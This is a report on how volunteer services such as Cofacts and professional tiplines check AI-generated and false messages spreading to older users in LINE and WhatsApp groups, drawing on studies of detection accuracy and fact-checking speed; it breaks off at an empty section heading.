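# Community Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Content in Private Messaging Groups

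## Encrypted group chats, older users and the content that reaches them

Community fact-checking in private messaging groups answers questions about doubtful messages that circulate on apps such as LINE (the main messenger in Taiwan) and WhatsApp (the main one in India and Brazil). Someone in a family or neighbourhood group gets a message they doubt, sends a copy to a checking service and receives an answer they can post back. The answer may come from volunteers, as at the Taiwanese project Cofacts, or from paid specialists who run a tipline, a messaging account that takes in doubtful content and returns fact-checks. Some developers have instead put checking software into the group itself.

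Many fact-checking services for private messaging groups were started with older relatives in mind, and most began by checking text rumours and reused photographs. They now also handle synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI made or substantially altered. People disagree about whether volunteers, specialists or software should check it. The choice depends on how much of the circulating content a service sees, whether it assesses synthetic media correctly, whether it can keep up, and whether older people believe and share less false content as a result. Much of the measured evidence predates cheap AI video or comes from younger people.

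### What encryption hides, and what forwarding removes

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the people in the chat, and not the company that runs the app, can read it. WhatsApp has applied it by default since 2016. In outline, each group member's phone holds a secret key that never leaves it and publishes a matching public key through WhatsApp's servers. When someone first posts in a group, their phone creates a new key for their posts and sends it to each of the other members separately, locked so that only that member's phone can open it. The phone then scrambles the post with the new key and uploads it, and the server passes the scrambled copy to the other members' phones, which unlock it. WhatsApp can tell which accounts are in the group and when they post, but it cannot tell from the scrambled data on its servers whether a post is a health rumour or a birthday greeting.

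Facebook can find copies of a false post and attach a warning to them. The operator of an encrypted app cannot, because it cannot read the messages. Fact-checkers cannot read them either, so they learn of a message only when someone in the chat sends it to them. Encryption does not prevent this, since it protects messages from outsiders and any member can still forward, screenshot or report them.

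LINE's version, called Letter Sealing, also encrypts ordinary chats end to end, but its coverage is less complete. It excludes public OpenChat rooms and conversations with official accounts, such as those run by businesses, news outlets and fact-checkers. LINE also lets members invite an automated account into an ordinary group, where it can receive what people post. WhatsApp has been much more restrictive about this, so checking services there mostly rely on people sending them messages.

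Forwarding makes content hard to trace even without encryption. When someone forwards a video to a family group, the app creates a new message that shows that relative's name but not the original poster, the original date or the chat it came from. A YouTube link still lets recipients find the channel, but a downloaded clip doesn't. Apps also tend to compress pictures and videos when sending them, which can remove any signed record in the file of how it was made.

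Many older people trust information because it comes from a relative or friend. For *Decoding how the older adults identify misinformation*, Wu, Wang and Yan (2025) interviewed people aged 60 and over in China and analysed 55 judgements that 18 of them had made about pieces of information, 38 of which were correct. One interviewee would not doubt anything from a close contact, and another took a picture as proof. Those who considered whether a public outlet such as television had carried the item had about seven times the odds of being right, though with so few cases the plausible range is from two to 25 times. The paper also lists personal sources among the significant influences, but its regression on the separate factors does not support this. For *When Trust Facilitates Risk*, Duan and He (2026) interviewed 35 Beijing residents and defined "older" as 50 and over, because many Chinese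 women retire at 50. They found that courtesy within close networks encourages people to pass things on and makes it awkward to correct them.

WhatsApp has tried to slow forwarding. The app labels any message that a user passed along rather than wrote as "Forwarded", and keeps a count inside the encrypted message, where phones can read it but the company cannot. Once a message is five or more forwards away from its author, the label changes to "Forwarded many times", and users can send it to only one chat at a time instead of the usual five. The label depends only on the number of forwards, so an accurate flood warning gets it as readily as a miracle cure. Saving a clip and uploading it again resets the count. LINE has no well-known equivalent, and a forwarded text there usually looks like something the sender typed.

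### AI-made is one question, false is another

People who ask a fact-checker "is this fake?" usually want to know both whether AI made the content and whether what it says is true, and the answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other.

An AI-generated video of a cat playing the piano makes no factual claim, so a checker only has to say that it is synthetic. Real cases are a little less clear. In early 2025 Taiwanese Facebook groups shared a "duet by a 90-year-old couple", which was AI-generated, according to *「九旬老夫婦二重奏」是虛構的AI生成影片* from Taiwan FactCheck Center, an organisation of professional checkers. The video misleads viewers about little beyond whether the couple exists. The Center's *網傳馬斯克批台灣遣返陸配亞亞是AI影片* describes a picture of a "skeleton flower" whose petals turn transparent in water. AI made the picture, but a real flower in Japan does this, though it looks different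 from the one pictured, so "fake" is accurate for the image but not for the claim about the petals.

A false text rumour has to be checked differently because there is no image or recording to examine. During the cold spells of early 2025, people shared a warning, attributed to a National Taiwan University doctor, announcing the first of ten cold days. Taiwan FactCheck Center only had to recognise the message, which had been circulating since 2018. Finding an earlier fact-check of the same claim or file is called matching, and most rumour-checking bots (software that automatically answers forwarded messages) work this way.

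Genuine clips also spread with false captions. Days after an F-35 crashed in Alaska in January 2025, a video spread with the claim that the US Air Force had lost another aircraft. The footage was real but showed a Soviet-era MiG-23 crashing at a Michigan air show in August 2023. A detector, software that estimates whether AI made or altered a file, could correctly report no sign of AI in this clip and leave the person who asked more convinced that the claim is true. The checker needs the original footage and its date.

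When a video shows an AI "doctor", fact-checkers have to check both whether the video is synthetic and whether the medical claim is true. "Doctor Chen Chi-ming" had a YouTube channel with more than 23,000 subscribers that gave health tips to middle-aged and elderly viewers. In one video he claimed that Taipei Veterans General Hospital had developed a bacterial therapy that cures diabetes in three months. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the Center consulted experts at Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security, who judged the videos probably synthetic because the stethoscope was wrong and the channel used two different faces under one name. To check the medical claim, the fact-checkers read studies, consulted other doctors and contacted two hospitals, which had never employed him and knew of no such therapy. The medical check was the one that mattered to a viewer with diabetes, and it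 would have been the only one needed if a real doctor had made the same claim on camera.

Some of what people send in is neither synthetic nor false, and a fact-checking service needs a way to label it as such. In one video submitted to Cofacts, a health-programme presenter warns families about these channels and says that an older viewer stopped treatment because of one. A volunteer marked the video as containing true information. The presenter advises viewers to look for a mouth that moves while the body stays still, among other signs of a fake. The volunteer added that checking for blurring around the lips, an older method, is no longer enough.

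### The synthetic content aimed at older viewers

Before the doctor videos, similar health claims spread as text. Around 2020, Liu, Ko and Hsu, in *Taiwan's elderly love messaging app LINE*, traced messages about "yam leaf milk", supposedly a cure for high blood pressure, to websites that mass-produce articles for advertising money. They heard about some older users who opened LINE to a screen filled by forty or fifty such feeds.

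The business model has survived, but the articles are now videos with a presenter in a white coat. Tseng and Chen, writing for Taiwan FactCheck Center, describe services in which a paying member enters a body part and a type of advice in a form, and software produces the title, script, narration and pictures. Experts at the cyber-security institute estimate that this costs almost nothing. Quality control is light. One presenter introduces himself as a doctor with 55 years of practice, then two minutes later says he has 35. He cites studies from Harvard, Oxford and Tokyo, but the fact-checkers could find none of them.

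These channels multiplied from the second half of 2025. Chen's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* reports a June 2026 joint analysis by the Center and the institute of 74 YouTube channels that regularly posted such videos. Nearly two-thirds had names built from the same few words about health and retirement. Several had Chinese names but Vietnamese, Polish or Portuguese words in their permanent handles, which the researchers took as a sign that somebody had created them in bulk for other markets. Fifteen switched overnight from health to government subsidies, financial crises or war.

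Figures from South Korea come closer to measuring prevalence. *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* (김, 2026) reported data that a legislator obtained from the country's health promotion institute, which had examined the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos on "senior health" posted in April 2026. Forty-two used AI, and 24 of those featured fake doctors or other experts. Real experts appeared in six. The same institute's survey is a reason not to read too much into these figures, because although 45.4% of people in their sixties looked for health information at least weekly, only 14.4% named YouTube as a source, against 49.7% for internet portals.

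Other fakes imitate real people. Scammers have cloned the faces and voices of several of Taiwan's best-known physicians to sell eye drops, supplements and lozenges. In one video that Chen describes, an imitation of the chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital offers to subsidise a remedy for pulmonary fibrosis out of his own pocket, after an introduction by a synthetic news anchor. The real surgeon has put up a notice outside his clinic saying that he does not sell medicine. In July 2026, videos used the image and voice of Tan Dun-tzu, a Taiwanese health personality, to sell drain cleaner and food products, as 李 (2026) reported in *譚敦慈遭AI冒名假代言！親揭「病史」打臉詐騙*. She rebutted them by explaining that she avoids seaweed because of a history of thyroid disease and does not use drain cleaner, facts that no detector could supply.

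Misleading AI-generated content also covers travel, disasters and politics, not only health. *AI-generated videos promise false train travel perks for elders* (FTV News, 2026) describes an AI presenter called A-Lin who told older viewers that a secret password would get them a free shuttle to their high-speed train. The video had more than 40,000 views. Taiwan FactCheck Center found that AI-generated scenes of destruction circulated in Taiwan as real footage after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025. An earlier case involved political voice cloning. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing (part II)* reports that a month before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, a recording circulated in which the candidate Lai Ching-te appeared to call himself immoral. The Center sent it to outside experts in media forensics.

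Nearly all of this evidence comes from YouTube and Facebook, because researchers can look there. Tseng and Chen follow the videos from YouTube into Facebook pages and groups. How many continue into family chats on LINE or WhatsApp is unknown, and view counts don't show viewers' ages. The most concrete sign that people act on the fakes is that patients have brought the products to the real doctor and asked whether to take them, though Chen does not give those patients' ages.

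### Are older people worse at spotting it?

In one web experiment, older people were worse than younger people at telling AI-generated still portraits from real photographs. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the experiment, which ran between August 2025 and January 2026 with 1,664 people aged 20 to 69. Each person saw 20 faces, one at a time, and chose "real" or "AI". Half were real photographs and half were AI versions from two image generators of July 2025, so guessing would score 50%. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, gives average accuracy as 88.5% for people in their twenties, 87.7% in their thirties, 80.5% in their forties, 71.8% in their fifties and 65.9% in their sixties.

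The drop was much steeper on phones, where group chats mostly happen. Kim and Kim estimate a loss of 0.61 percentage points per year of age on a phone and 0.23 on a computer. Across a forty-year age gap, that adds up to about 24 points on a phone and about nine on a computer, although the computer figure is less certain because few of the older participants used one. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points below men. Older participants also had less confidence in their ability to spot AI and less exposure to it, and in the phone group these two differences statistically account for roughly a fifth of the age effect. The Nation (2026), writing about that spring's Yale Youth Poll, reported that Americans aged 18 to 34 overwhelmingly believed they could detect AI images.

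A second experiment, with an older sample, supports the same conclusion. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 61 people aged 18 to 37 and 86 people aged 60 to 89 to rate how real faces looked on an 11-point scale while lying in a brain scanner. Both groups rated the AI faces as more real than the photographs, by 0.25 points in the younger group and 1.11 in the older. The older volunteers were healthy and had more years of education than the younger ones, so poor schooling doesn't explain the result. But participants saw each face for three seconds, and the faces came from StyleGAN2, a generator from around 2020.

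The two experiments found different patterns of error among older people. Washburn and colleagues found that age made no difference to ratings of real photographs, but older people were more likely to accept fakes. In the portrait experiment, Kim and colleagues found no bias towards answering "real" at any age, and people in their sixties mistook photographs for AI images about as often as the reverse. Telling older relatives to be more suspicious should help if the first pattern is typical. If the second is, that advice would mostly replace mistakes about fakes with mistakes about real pictures, and older people would need someone else to tell them which images are real.

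Research does not consistently show that older people are worse at spotting fake videos. Washburn and colleagues cite an overview that found no consistent link with age, but note that the studies behind it were not designed to look for one. Two from 2023 show how the results vary. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, each additional ten years of age was associated with a 3.3-point higher chance of identifying the one AI-altered video, though most people in every group missed it. In *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, 46% of adults' responses to fake videos were correct, compared with 80% of responses from Carnegie Mellon University students. The adults were drawn from the general population, not specifically from older people, and differed from students at a leading technical university in more than age. Both studies predate current video generators.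 Results for photographs also do not carry over to video. The University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026) reports that participants could not identify fake photographs but did better than software on fake videos.

Many of the Taiwanese scams rely on voices, but there is little evidence on older listeners. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) analysed data from 1,768 participants but reports accuracy by age only for ages 18 to 49. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites earlier work in which older German speakers were less likely than younger ones to detect AI-generated audio, but that sample included nobody over 64. Neither age range covers a 75-year-old who receives a voice message in a doctor's cloned voice.

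People who struggle to spot a synthetic face will also not necessarily fall for a fraud. In *Auntie, Please Don't Fall for Those Smooth Talkers*, Deng, He and colleagues (2025) cite US consumer fraud figures in which the share of people who are victims falls with age, from 9.1% of those aged 55 to 64 to 7.3% of those aged 65 to 74 and 6.5% of those over 75. They also point out that older victims are less likely to report the fraud, which could account for some of the decline.

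## The case for volunteer fact-checkers

Some people in Taiwanese chat groups were already checking rumours before anyone built a service for it. In 2016, Johnson Liang, a software developer, noticed more and more false messages on LINE, looked them up online and shared what he found. Stempeck (2023) reports in *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts* that Liang then realised others were probably doing the same thing alone. Much of this effort was wasted. Forwarding a rumour to another chat takes a few taps, but Billion Lee (2022) points out in *The Bot Fighting Disinformation* that a correction posted in one chat doesn't help people in the next chat that gets the same message.

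Liang took the problem to a hackathon run by g0v, a Taiwanese community of civic-minded programmers, and he and Billion Lee founded Cofacts there in late 2016. Their first bot added words such as "debunk" to whatever a user forwarded, searched the web and returned the top results. These often came from content farms, the kind of site that had spread the yam leaf milk cure, so the founders asked volunteers to write the answers instead. The service opened to LINE users in March 2017.

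Billion Lee (2024), in *How Cofacts is Combating Disinformation through Civic Collaboration*, recalls messages from Taiwan's debate over same-sex marriage claiming that a child's same-sex partner would inherit the parents' estate. She writes that accurate information was available online and in the press, but ordinary people had trouble finding it. If one volunteer finds it and writes an answer, a bot can send that answer to everyone who later forwards the message to it.

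### One message, from forward to answer

The anthropologist Mei-chun Lee, who began following Cofacts closely around 2017, describes one such exchange in *Checking Facts by a Bot*. Someone in a group of her friends had posted a warning that California would legalise recreational marijuana the next day. According to the message, sellers were putting the drug in sweets and labelling it THC so that buyers wouldn't notice, and anyone who took them to Singapore, Malaysia or the Philippines would face a death sentence for drug dealing. Lee forwarded the message to the Cofacts account, as she might have to another friend.

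The bot searched its database and returned two similar messages, along with an option for "neither of these". Lee chose the one that was almost identical to hers but named Canada instead of California. Two volunteers had answered it. One had marked it as containing misinformation, and the other had decided that it wasn't a matter for fact-checking. Lee opened the first answer, which 169 people had rated as useful and four had not. The volunteer had written that Canadian shops need government permission to sell marijuana and that an ordinary supermarket doesn't stock food containing it, and had linked to a source. Below the answer, the bot called its author "a kind person" and told Lee to read the other reply too and judge for herself. It also asked whether the answer had helped, offered a link for writing a better one and reminded her to forward the answer to the chat the rumour came from.

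All this took a few clicks, but the answer didn't fit very well. It described Canadian shops to someone asking about California, and it left out the death penalty in Singapore, which a relative with a flight booked would probably most want to know about.

If nothing in the database matches, the user can submit the message as a new entry, which the website publishes for volunteers to see. According to the documentation for Cofacts' open dataset, each entry is a text, image, video or audio file, stored with a scrambled code in place of the sender's identity. When other people forward the same thing, the database adds their requests to the entry, at most one per person, and they can say why they doubt it. A volunteer can attach one reply to several versions of a rumour. Readers rate the reply separately for each message, because a reply that settles one version may be useless for another. In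 the marijuana case, a reader could mark down the Canadian answer to a Californian question without lowering its score where it fitted.

To write a reply, a volunteer picks a label, explains the answer in up to 140 characters (which hold much more in Chinese than in English), and adds references. Mei-chun Lee tried it at a volunteers' meetup in November 2017. She chose a message claiming that South Korean restaurants make vegetables out of chemicals, with a clip from Korean television as proof. After several searches, she found a news site that had used the same footage in an item about the model food that Japanese restaurants display. Her reply took about twenty minutes. When a volunteer publishes a reply, the bot can notify everyone who has asked about that message. LINE normally charges for this notification feature but has donated it to Cofacts.

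The labels are "contains true information", "contains misinformation", "contains personal opinions" and "not related to fact-checking". Liang added the opinion label in August 2017 because volunteers kept opening messages they disagreed with but could not refute. If they skipped such a message, it stayed in the queue, where the next volunteer wasted time on it too. A volunteer who uses this label doesn't have to prove anything but should link to other points of view. None of the labels shows whether AI made a file. A volunteer who thinks a video is synthetic has to say so in the text and choose a label based on the claims in the video.

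### Why the founders want it open

Cofacts publishes its software, messages and replies, and lets anyone reuse the data if they credit the community and share the result on the same terms. Stempeck reports that the founders released the data partly because people kept asking which rumours were circulating most, and the team was too busy to analyse the data itself. Other developers have since connected their own bots to the database, including Auntie Meiyu, which operates in LINE groups. Researchers use it too. *US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* combines Cofacts data with language models to study misinformation on LINE, Facebook and the Taiwanese forum PTT.

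The collection isn't a random sample of what people post in private chats, though. According to its documentation, Cofacts' users may not resemble LINE users in general, and some submitted messages may never have circulated.

Anyone who logs in with a social media account, such as Google or Facebook, can publish a reply without a test or an editor's approval. Replies carry a username, which need not be a real name. Professional fact-checkers may post too, but their replies get no special status. Billion Lee told Stempeck that she wants doctors, nurses, teachers and professional checkers to work as one community, and that a newcomer has as much authority on the site as she does. Part of her reasoning is that credentials only persuade people who respect them. Mei-chun Lee cites a 2020 Reuters Institute survey in which 24% of Taiwanese trusted the news, one of the lowest figures among the 40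 countries and regions surveyed. A journalist's credentials may not persuade a relative who thinks journalists are biased.

The founders also want speed. They say a conventional fact-check takes three hours to three days to produce, and that waiting for approval delays a reply. Liang adds an educational reason, which is that media literacy courses teach people how to check a claim but seldom give them real claims to practise on.

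One argument for allowing several replies to the same message is that this can make fact-checks more persuasive. Wikipedia's contributors edit a single article together, whereas a Cofacts volunteer who finds an existing reply unconvincing can add another with better references or a tone closer to the way people talk at home. The bot asks readers whether a reply helped and why, and volunteers can see the answers, so in principle they can learn which explanations work for which readers. The founders also don't think any one person should decide what is true. The Cofacts website states a belief that there is "no omniscient judge" and invites people to fact-check the fact-checkers.

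On Community Notes, the volunteer system on the social network X, users write notes about misleading posts, but an algorithm shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites simulations in which this algorithm withheld a substantial share of helpful notes, and in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. Cofacts doesn't require this kind of agreement before showing a reply. Someone can add a bad reply there, or try to vote a good one down the list, but can't stop the bot from showing the good one.

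### Bias and manipulation

People with an agenda can also volunteer. In 2018 a journalist asked the Cofacts team what they would do if malicious volunteers or automated accounts took over, and they admitted that they had no solution. Since then they have usually answered that everyone can see what such people do. Kuan-Wei Chen (2026), in *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management*, accepts that this visibility does not remove the risk of bias or coordinated manipulation, but argues that it allows others to respond. Anyone can read a slanted reply, rate it as unhelpful or post evidence against it.

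Mei-chun Lee describes two early tests. In May 2019 somebody flooded one hoax message with spam replies. The team discussed what to do and reached no conclusion, but readers soon voted a better reply to the top. In early 2020 a volunteer posted a reply that swore at users and didn't address the rumour. The team deleted it and published a removal procedure, but didn't say what kinds of reply it would remove. The administrators now also block accounts, hide everything those accounts have submitted and post public notices explaining why. If all else fails, Liang says, others can copy the data and software and start again under different rules.

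Obvious spam is easier to deal with than a well-written reply that is subtly wrong, which stays up until someone who knows better happens to read it. Often it is the only reply. In the study described below, about 61% of the requests that Zhao and Naaman used to check accuracy had an answer from only one volunteer and 28% had two answers, so roughly one in nine had three or more. Most people in this sample who forwarded a message would have found just one view, unlike the person asking about the marijuana rumour, who could compare two.

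### How the volunteers compared with professionals

The best evidence for the volunteer model concerns text and predates cheap AI video. Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, compared Cofacts with two professional Taiwanese sites, Taiwan FactCheck Center and MyGoPen, a company that began as a volunteer project to help older people spot scams. Their Cofacts data, obtained at the end of July 2021, contained more than 60,000 requests and 55,000 replies. They also collected 2,631 articles that the professional sites published between November 2015 and May 2021.

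Zhao and Naaman first had to work out which requests and articles dealt with the same rumour. They compared the text of each request with the title and summary of each article using Jaro-Winkler similarity, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when two texts share many characters in roughly the same positions, with extra credit if they begin alike. A pair counted as a match if it scored at least 0.6 and the two checks appeared within 45 days of each other. To test the method, two native speakers read 200 pairs. Two of the 100 pairs scoring above 0.7 were about different things, and 37 of the 100 scoring below 0.6 were about the same thing, so the method misses many real matches but rarely produces false ones. The test left out scores between 0.6 and 0.7, which the study also counted as matches. Zhao and Naaman say results were similar with a threshold of 0.7.

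The matches covered 46.4% of the professional articles but only 2.4% of the volunteers' fact-checks. The comparison therefore provides little direct evidence about the other 97.6%, many of which address rumours that professionals never checked. COVID-19 messages were the most likely to have a professional counterpart, at about 10%, compared with under 2% for both party politics and advertisements. Health and food safety was by far the largest topic on Cofacts, with more than 11,000 entries, about 3.6% of which had a match.

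#### Speed

Professionals had published an article before the Cofacts user asked in 897 of the matched pairs. In 454 of these, just over half, the volunteer simply linked to one of the two professional sites. The median wait for a volunteer's reply was 17 minutes when a professional check already existed, and about 12 hours longer when professionals never covered the rumour. Zhao and Naaman acknowledge that some of that gap may exist because professionals avoid the hardest questions.

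Volunteers on X may work differently, although researchers disagree about how much. Stewart (2025), in *Community Notes*, found that note-writers rely very little on professional fact-checks, while *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites other work that found they rely on them frequently.

Cofacts volunteers were much quicker to answer new questions. They answered first in 754 (86%) of the 879 cases with no earlier professional article. Counting by calendar day, volunteers were ahead in 618 cases, professionals were ahead in 65, and the two tied in 196. Professionals did relatively better on slower cases, coming first in 40 of the 184 that neither side answered within a day, compared with 25 of the other 695. In new cases about health and food safety, volunteers were ahead in 212 and professionals in ten.

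The 86% suggests that when someone forwards a message that nobody has checked yet, a volunteer is likely to answer before a professional article appears. It doesn't mean that volunteers usually get to a rumour first, because the count excludes the 897 pairs in which professionals had finished before the question arrived. The volunteers also had a head start, since timing started when someone asked Cofacts, and the professionals might not have heard of the rumour by then.

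#### Accuracy

To measure accuracy, Zhao and Naaman treated the professional verdict as correct and compared it with the majority of the volunteers' "true" and "false" labels. They dropped cases where professionals had published first, since a volunteer could have copied the answer. They also removed requests where someone had forwarded a professional fact-check and asked whether it was right, which left 321 messages.

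| | Professionals: true | Professionals: false |
|---|---|---|
| **Volunteers: true** | 12 | 4 |
| **Volunteers: false** | 0 | 305 |

The volunteers and the professionals agreed on 317 of the 321 messages, or 98.8%. This rate is less impressive than it sounds, because almost every message in the sample was false. Someone who answered "false" every time without reading the messages would have agreed with the professionals on 309, or 96.3%.

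A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this. It measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each side says "true" and "false". Volunteers said "true" 16 times and professionals 12 times, so the agreement expected by chance is (16 × 12 + 305 × 309) ÷ 321², or about 0.917. Kappa is the observed agreement minus this figure, divided by the most that it could have been:

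κ = (0.988 − 0.917) ÷ (1 − 0.917) ≈ 0.85

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zhao and Naaman don't report kappa, but the estimate of 0.85 is high by the usual standards, and the volunteers were clearly doing more than guessing "false". The estimate is rough because there were so few true messages, and a plausible range is about 0.7 to nearly 1.

In all four disagreements, volunteers accepted something that professionals had rejected. These made up a quarter of the 16 messages that volunteers called true, but not all of them were plain mistakes. In a case about a church, both sides gave similar explanations but chose different labels. In another, about a haze warning, both were right at the time they wrote. A third was about whether voters had to wear masks at polling stations. The fourth is the most relevant to the fake doctors now on YouTube.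 The volunteer confirmed that a new medical technology was on the market, but MyGoPen asked a hospital, which said that it didn't have it. A web search can show that a treatment exists without showing whether the hospital in the message offers it.

The table also leaves out some possible errors because the comparison used only the labels "true" and "false". About a third of all replies on Cofacts labelled the message an opinion or impossible to fact-check. If a volunteer had wrongly labelled a dangerous health claim an opinion, it would not have counted as an error.

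#### How the answers read

In the last part of the study, seven Taiwanese graduate students rated fact-checks from 40 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. Each student read one fact-check from each pair. The professional articles scored slightly higher for objectivity (4.16 against 3.79) and persuasiveness (4.14 against 3.83), and the volunteers' replies scored slightly higher for clarity (4.24 against 4.01). Zhao and Naaman had left out replies that only linked to another site, so the students saw some of the volunteers' fuller replies.

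Clarity matters in an answer that someone will read on a phone between family photos, and the result fits the founders' advice to write as if talking to friends. But the raters were students at a prestigious university, so we can't tell from their scores whether a 75-year-old would find the volunteers' replies clearer, or would believe them.

### Who writes the replies

By July 2021, 1,823 people had answered at least one request on Cofacts, but 1,102 of them had done so only once. One account had written about 48% of all replies. Eight others, each with more than 1,000 replies, had written about 33%, and the remaining 1,814 people had written less than a fifth.

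Zhao and Naaman do not name the person behind the largest account. A biography published with Billion Lee's 2022 article credits her with most of the database's content, so the project has depended on a central contributor.

The speed result doesn't depend on these nine accounts alone. When Zhao and Naaman removed them, the other volunteers still answered new questions before professionals in more than 80% of cases. They were slower overall, with about 61% of their replies coming more than a day after the request, compared with about 40% for the heaviest users. The 98.8% accuracy figure, however, mostly describes a few very experienced people. Of the 363 replies in the accuracy comparison, the largest account wrote 222 and people outside the top nine wrote only 66.

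Much of the research on crowds asks many ordinary people to rate the same claim and averages their answers, so that individual mistakes cancel out. Cofacts instead gives a small number of motivated people a place to work, which is also how Zhao and Naaman describe it. Its openness helped because those people could join without press credentials. It is much less clear that a newcomer's reply is as reliable as theirs, or that the service would keep its quality if one or two of them stopped.

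The founders know they need more people. They hold a meetup every two months, and at the one Mei-chun Lee joined, 18 volunteers split into teams and dealt with 123 rumours in an afternoon, competing for a box of fried chicken. The site also awards points and titles. Still, Cofacts says fewer than 12 active volunteers reply in a typical week. In MIT Solve's *Accelerating crowd-sourced fact-checking chatbot system*, a funding proposal, the team conceded that volunteers could hardly cope during elections, so it proposed paying contributors for eligible replies and forming a small official team that would work to the standards of the International Fact-Checking Network, the main professional body.

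### Correcting parents through a bot

Mei-chun Lee's fieldwork from 2014 to 2020 shows what many of these volunteers saw as their purpose. They often talked about rumours from parents and older relatives. One meetup fell on the Double Ninth Festival, when people in Taiwan honour the elderly. The invitation said that tradition called for volunteers to wash their mothers' feet, but that today they should debunk rumours for them instead.

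Lee thinks this underestimates older people. She points to the bright "good morning" pictures, with a greeting over flowers or scenery, that they make and send each other on LINE. Her mother's friend could add a filter, words and stickers to a photograph in seconds. Lee knows of no decisive evidence that older people forward more rumours than others. When they do forward a rumour, such as a health warning, she argues that they are often trying to look after someone, as they are when they send the pictures. Many rumours on Cofacts open with "my dear friends" or end by asking the reader to share with loved ones.

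A correction can hurt when the false message was sent out of kindness. A son who tells his mother that her cancer tip is nonsense also rejects that kindness, possibly in front of the whole family. Duan and He found similar awkwardness about correcting people in close networks when they interviewed people in Beijing. One volunteer told Lee that the bot solved this problem because the volunteer could just forward its message instead of telling a parent they were wrong. The bot's messages suit this use because they credit a "kind person" and leave the conclusion to the reader.

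Younger people also used the bot to win arguments. During Taiwan's disputes over pensions and same-sex marriage, Lee writes, they often brought Cofacts into a family chat to support a view they already held. She also doubts that everyone can benefit from its openness. Writing a reply requires skill with search engines, and choosing between conflicting replies requires patience and some confidence. An older person who wants to know whether to take a supplement may not want to weigh several viewpoints. In her manuscript, Lee concludes that Cofacts could deepen the divide between generations. The abstract of the version in *Current Anthropology*, which a library catalogue lists under Lee, Boyer and colleagues (2024), is more hopeful, adding that the service can create new connections of care and restart conversations that had broken down.

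By May 2025 Lee was describing correction itself as "carework". Bui's *Misinformation in Taiwan* reports that Lee told a fact-checking forum in Taipei that many people already did this work, through media literacy workshops for older people and carefully designed bots. Cofacts also runs such workshops, according to Rights CoLab, which has profiled it. The Cofacts website encourages volunteers to invite their parents to join.

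Lee's account explains why a relative might prefer forwarding a bot's answer to writing one. It cannot show how parents reacted to the answers, because she did her fieldwork among the programmers and volunteers, not the parents. Her fieldwork also ended before AI-generated presenters became common. A parent who has watched a video of an AI-generated doctor recommending a remedy may be harder to convince with 140 characters and a link than one who has read a chain message.

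### The Thai version

Because the code is open, others can reuse the parts of the model that suit them. Thai organisations did this with Cofact (without the final "s"). According to Cofact, eight organisations, including Thailand's public broadcaster and its health promotion foundation, signed a declaration against fake news at a conference in mid-2019. Audrey Tang, then a Taiwanese government minister, spoke there about Cofacts, and a collaboration followed. Two Thai groups, ChangeFusion and OpenDream, run the service. The Taiwanese founders helped it get money from a German foundation, which Stempeck notes did not fund the original.

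The Thai service was still publishing in December 2025, when Cofact (2025) warned readers that quoting an AI system's answer can become a way to pick evidence for what they already believe. Like the Taiwanese service, it aims to turn everyone into a fact-checker and lets the public send doubtful content to a chatbot. But in Thailand an editorial team receives the messages, works with volunteers to verify them, and passes the results to social media and mainstream news outlets.

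## The case for specialist checkers

Thailand's Cofact lets anyone submit a message but makes editors responsible for the answer. Advocates of specialist checking would go further for synthetic media and have trained staff examine the files, with access to forensic tools and outside experts, while the public only supplies tips. A volunteer can look up Canadian marijuana law, but a leaked phone call may exist only in the chat, so somebody has to examine the recording itself.

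*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes this work at the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, through which the human rights organisation WITNESS connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensics experts. Two of the cases required skills that few volunteers have. In one, from 2025, a team of experts tested an alleged recording of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure discussing his influence over the country's media by making an AI clone of his voice and comparing it with the recording. In the other, a linguist who was a native Spanish speaker studied the speech rhythms and grammar in a supposed recording of Evo Morales, the former Bolivian president, and helped confirm that it was authentic.

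Experts can also catch detection software's errors. A detector flagged a video from a Georgian court case against protesters as AI because it had blurred parts and a red circle drawn on it. The experts recognised both as ordinary editing. A volunteer who trusted the detector might have told people that real footage was fake. Another Georgian case involved a phone call in which a senior clergyman seemed to withdraw his support for the protests. The fact-checkers wanted to know whether the voice was his and whether AI had produced it. A detector can help only with the second question, since a human impersonator leaves no trace of AI.

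Wojciak and anlen work for WITNESS, and they don't report how often the experts were right. They acknowledge that the experts sometimes didn't know the local language and context, and then had to rely on the tools without being able to spot their mistakes. A volunteer from the region might have noticed an odd accent at once.

### From forward to answer

Specialists usually receive tips from private chats through a tipline. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) traces the first official fact-checking tipline on WhatsApp to India's 2019 general election. PROTO, an Indian media-training startup, ran it on Check, open-source software from the non-profit Meedan.

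The user forwards a doubtful message to the tipline's number, as they would to a friend. The organisation receives only that message and cannot see the rest of the chat. The software then searches existing fact-checks and replies immediately if it finds a match. In Shahi and Hale's illustration, someone asks about alkaline foods and COVID-19 and gets an immediate answer because a fact-checker has already dealt with the question.

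If there is no match, the message joins a queue. A member of staff decides whether it contains a checkable claim, then researches it and publishes an answer, which the software sends to the person who asked. WhatsApp lets organisations reply freely only for 24 hours after a user's last message. After that, they have to begin with a message template that WhatsApp has approved.

Staff also have to clear out messages that aren't tips. Shahi and Hale found people asking for the capital of India or trying to join a news group. Others sent reminders soon after their first message, apparently without realising that a person had to do the research.

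### How matching works

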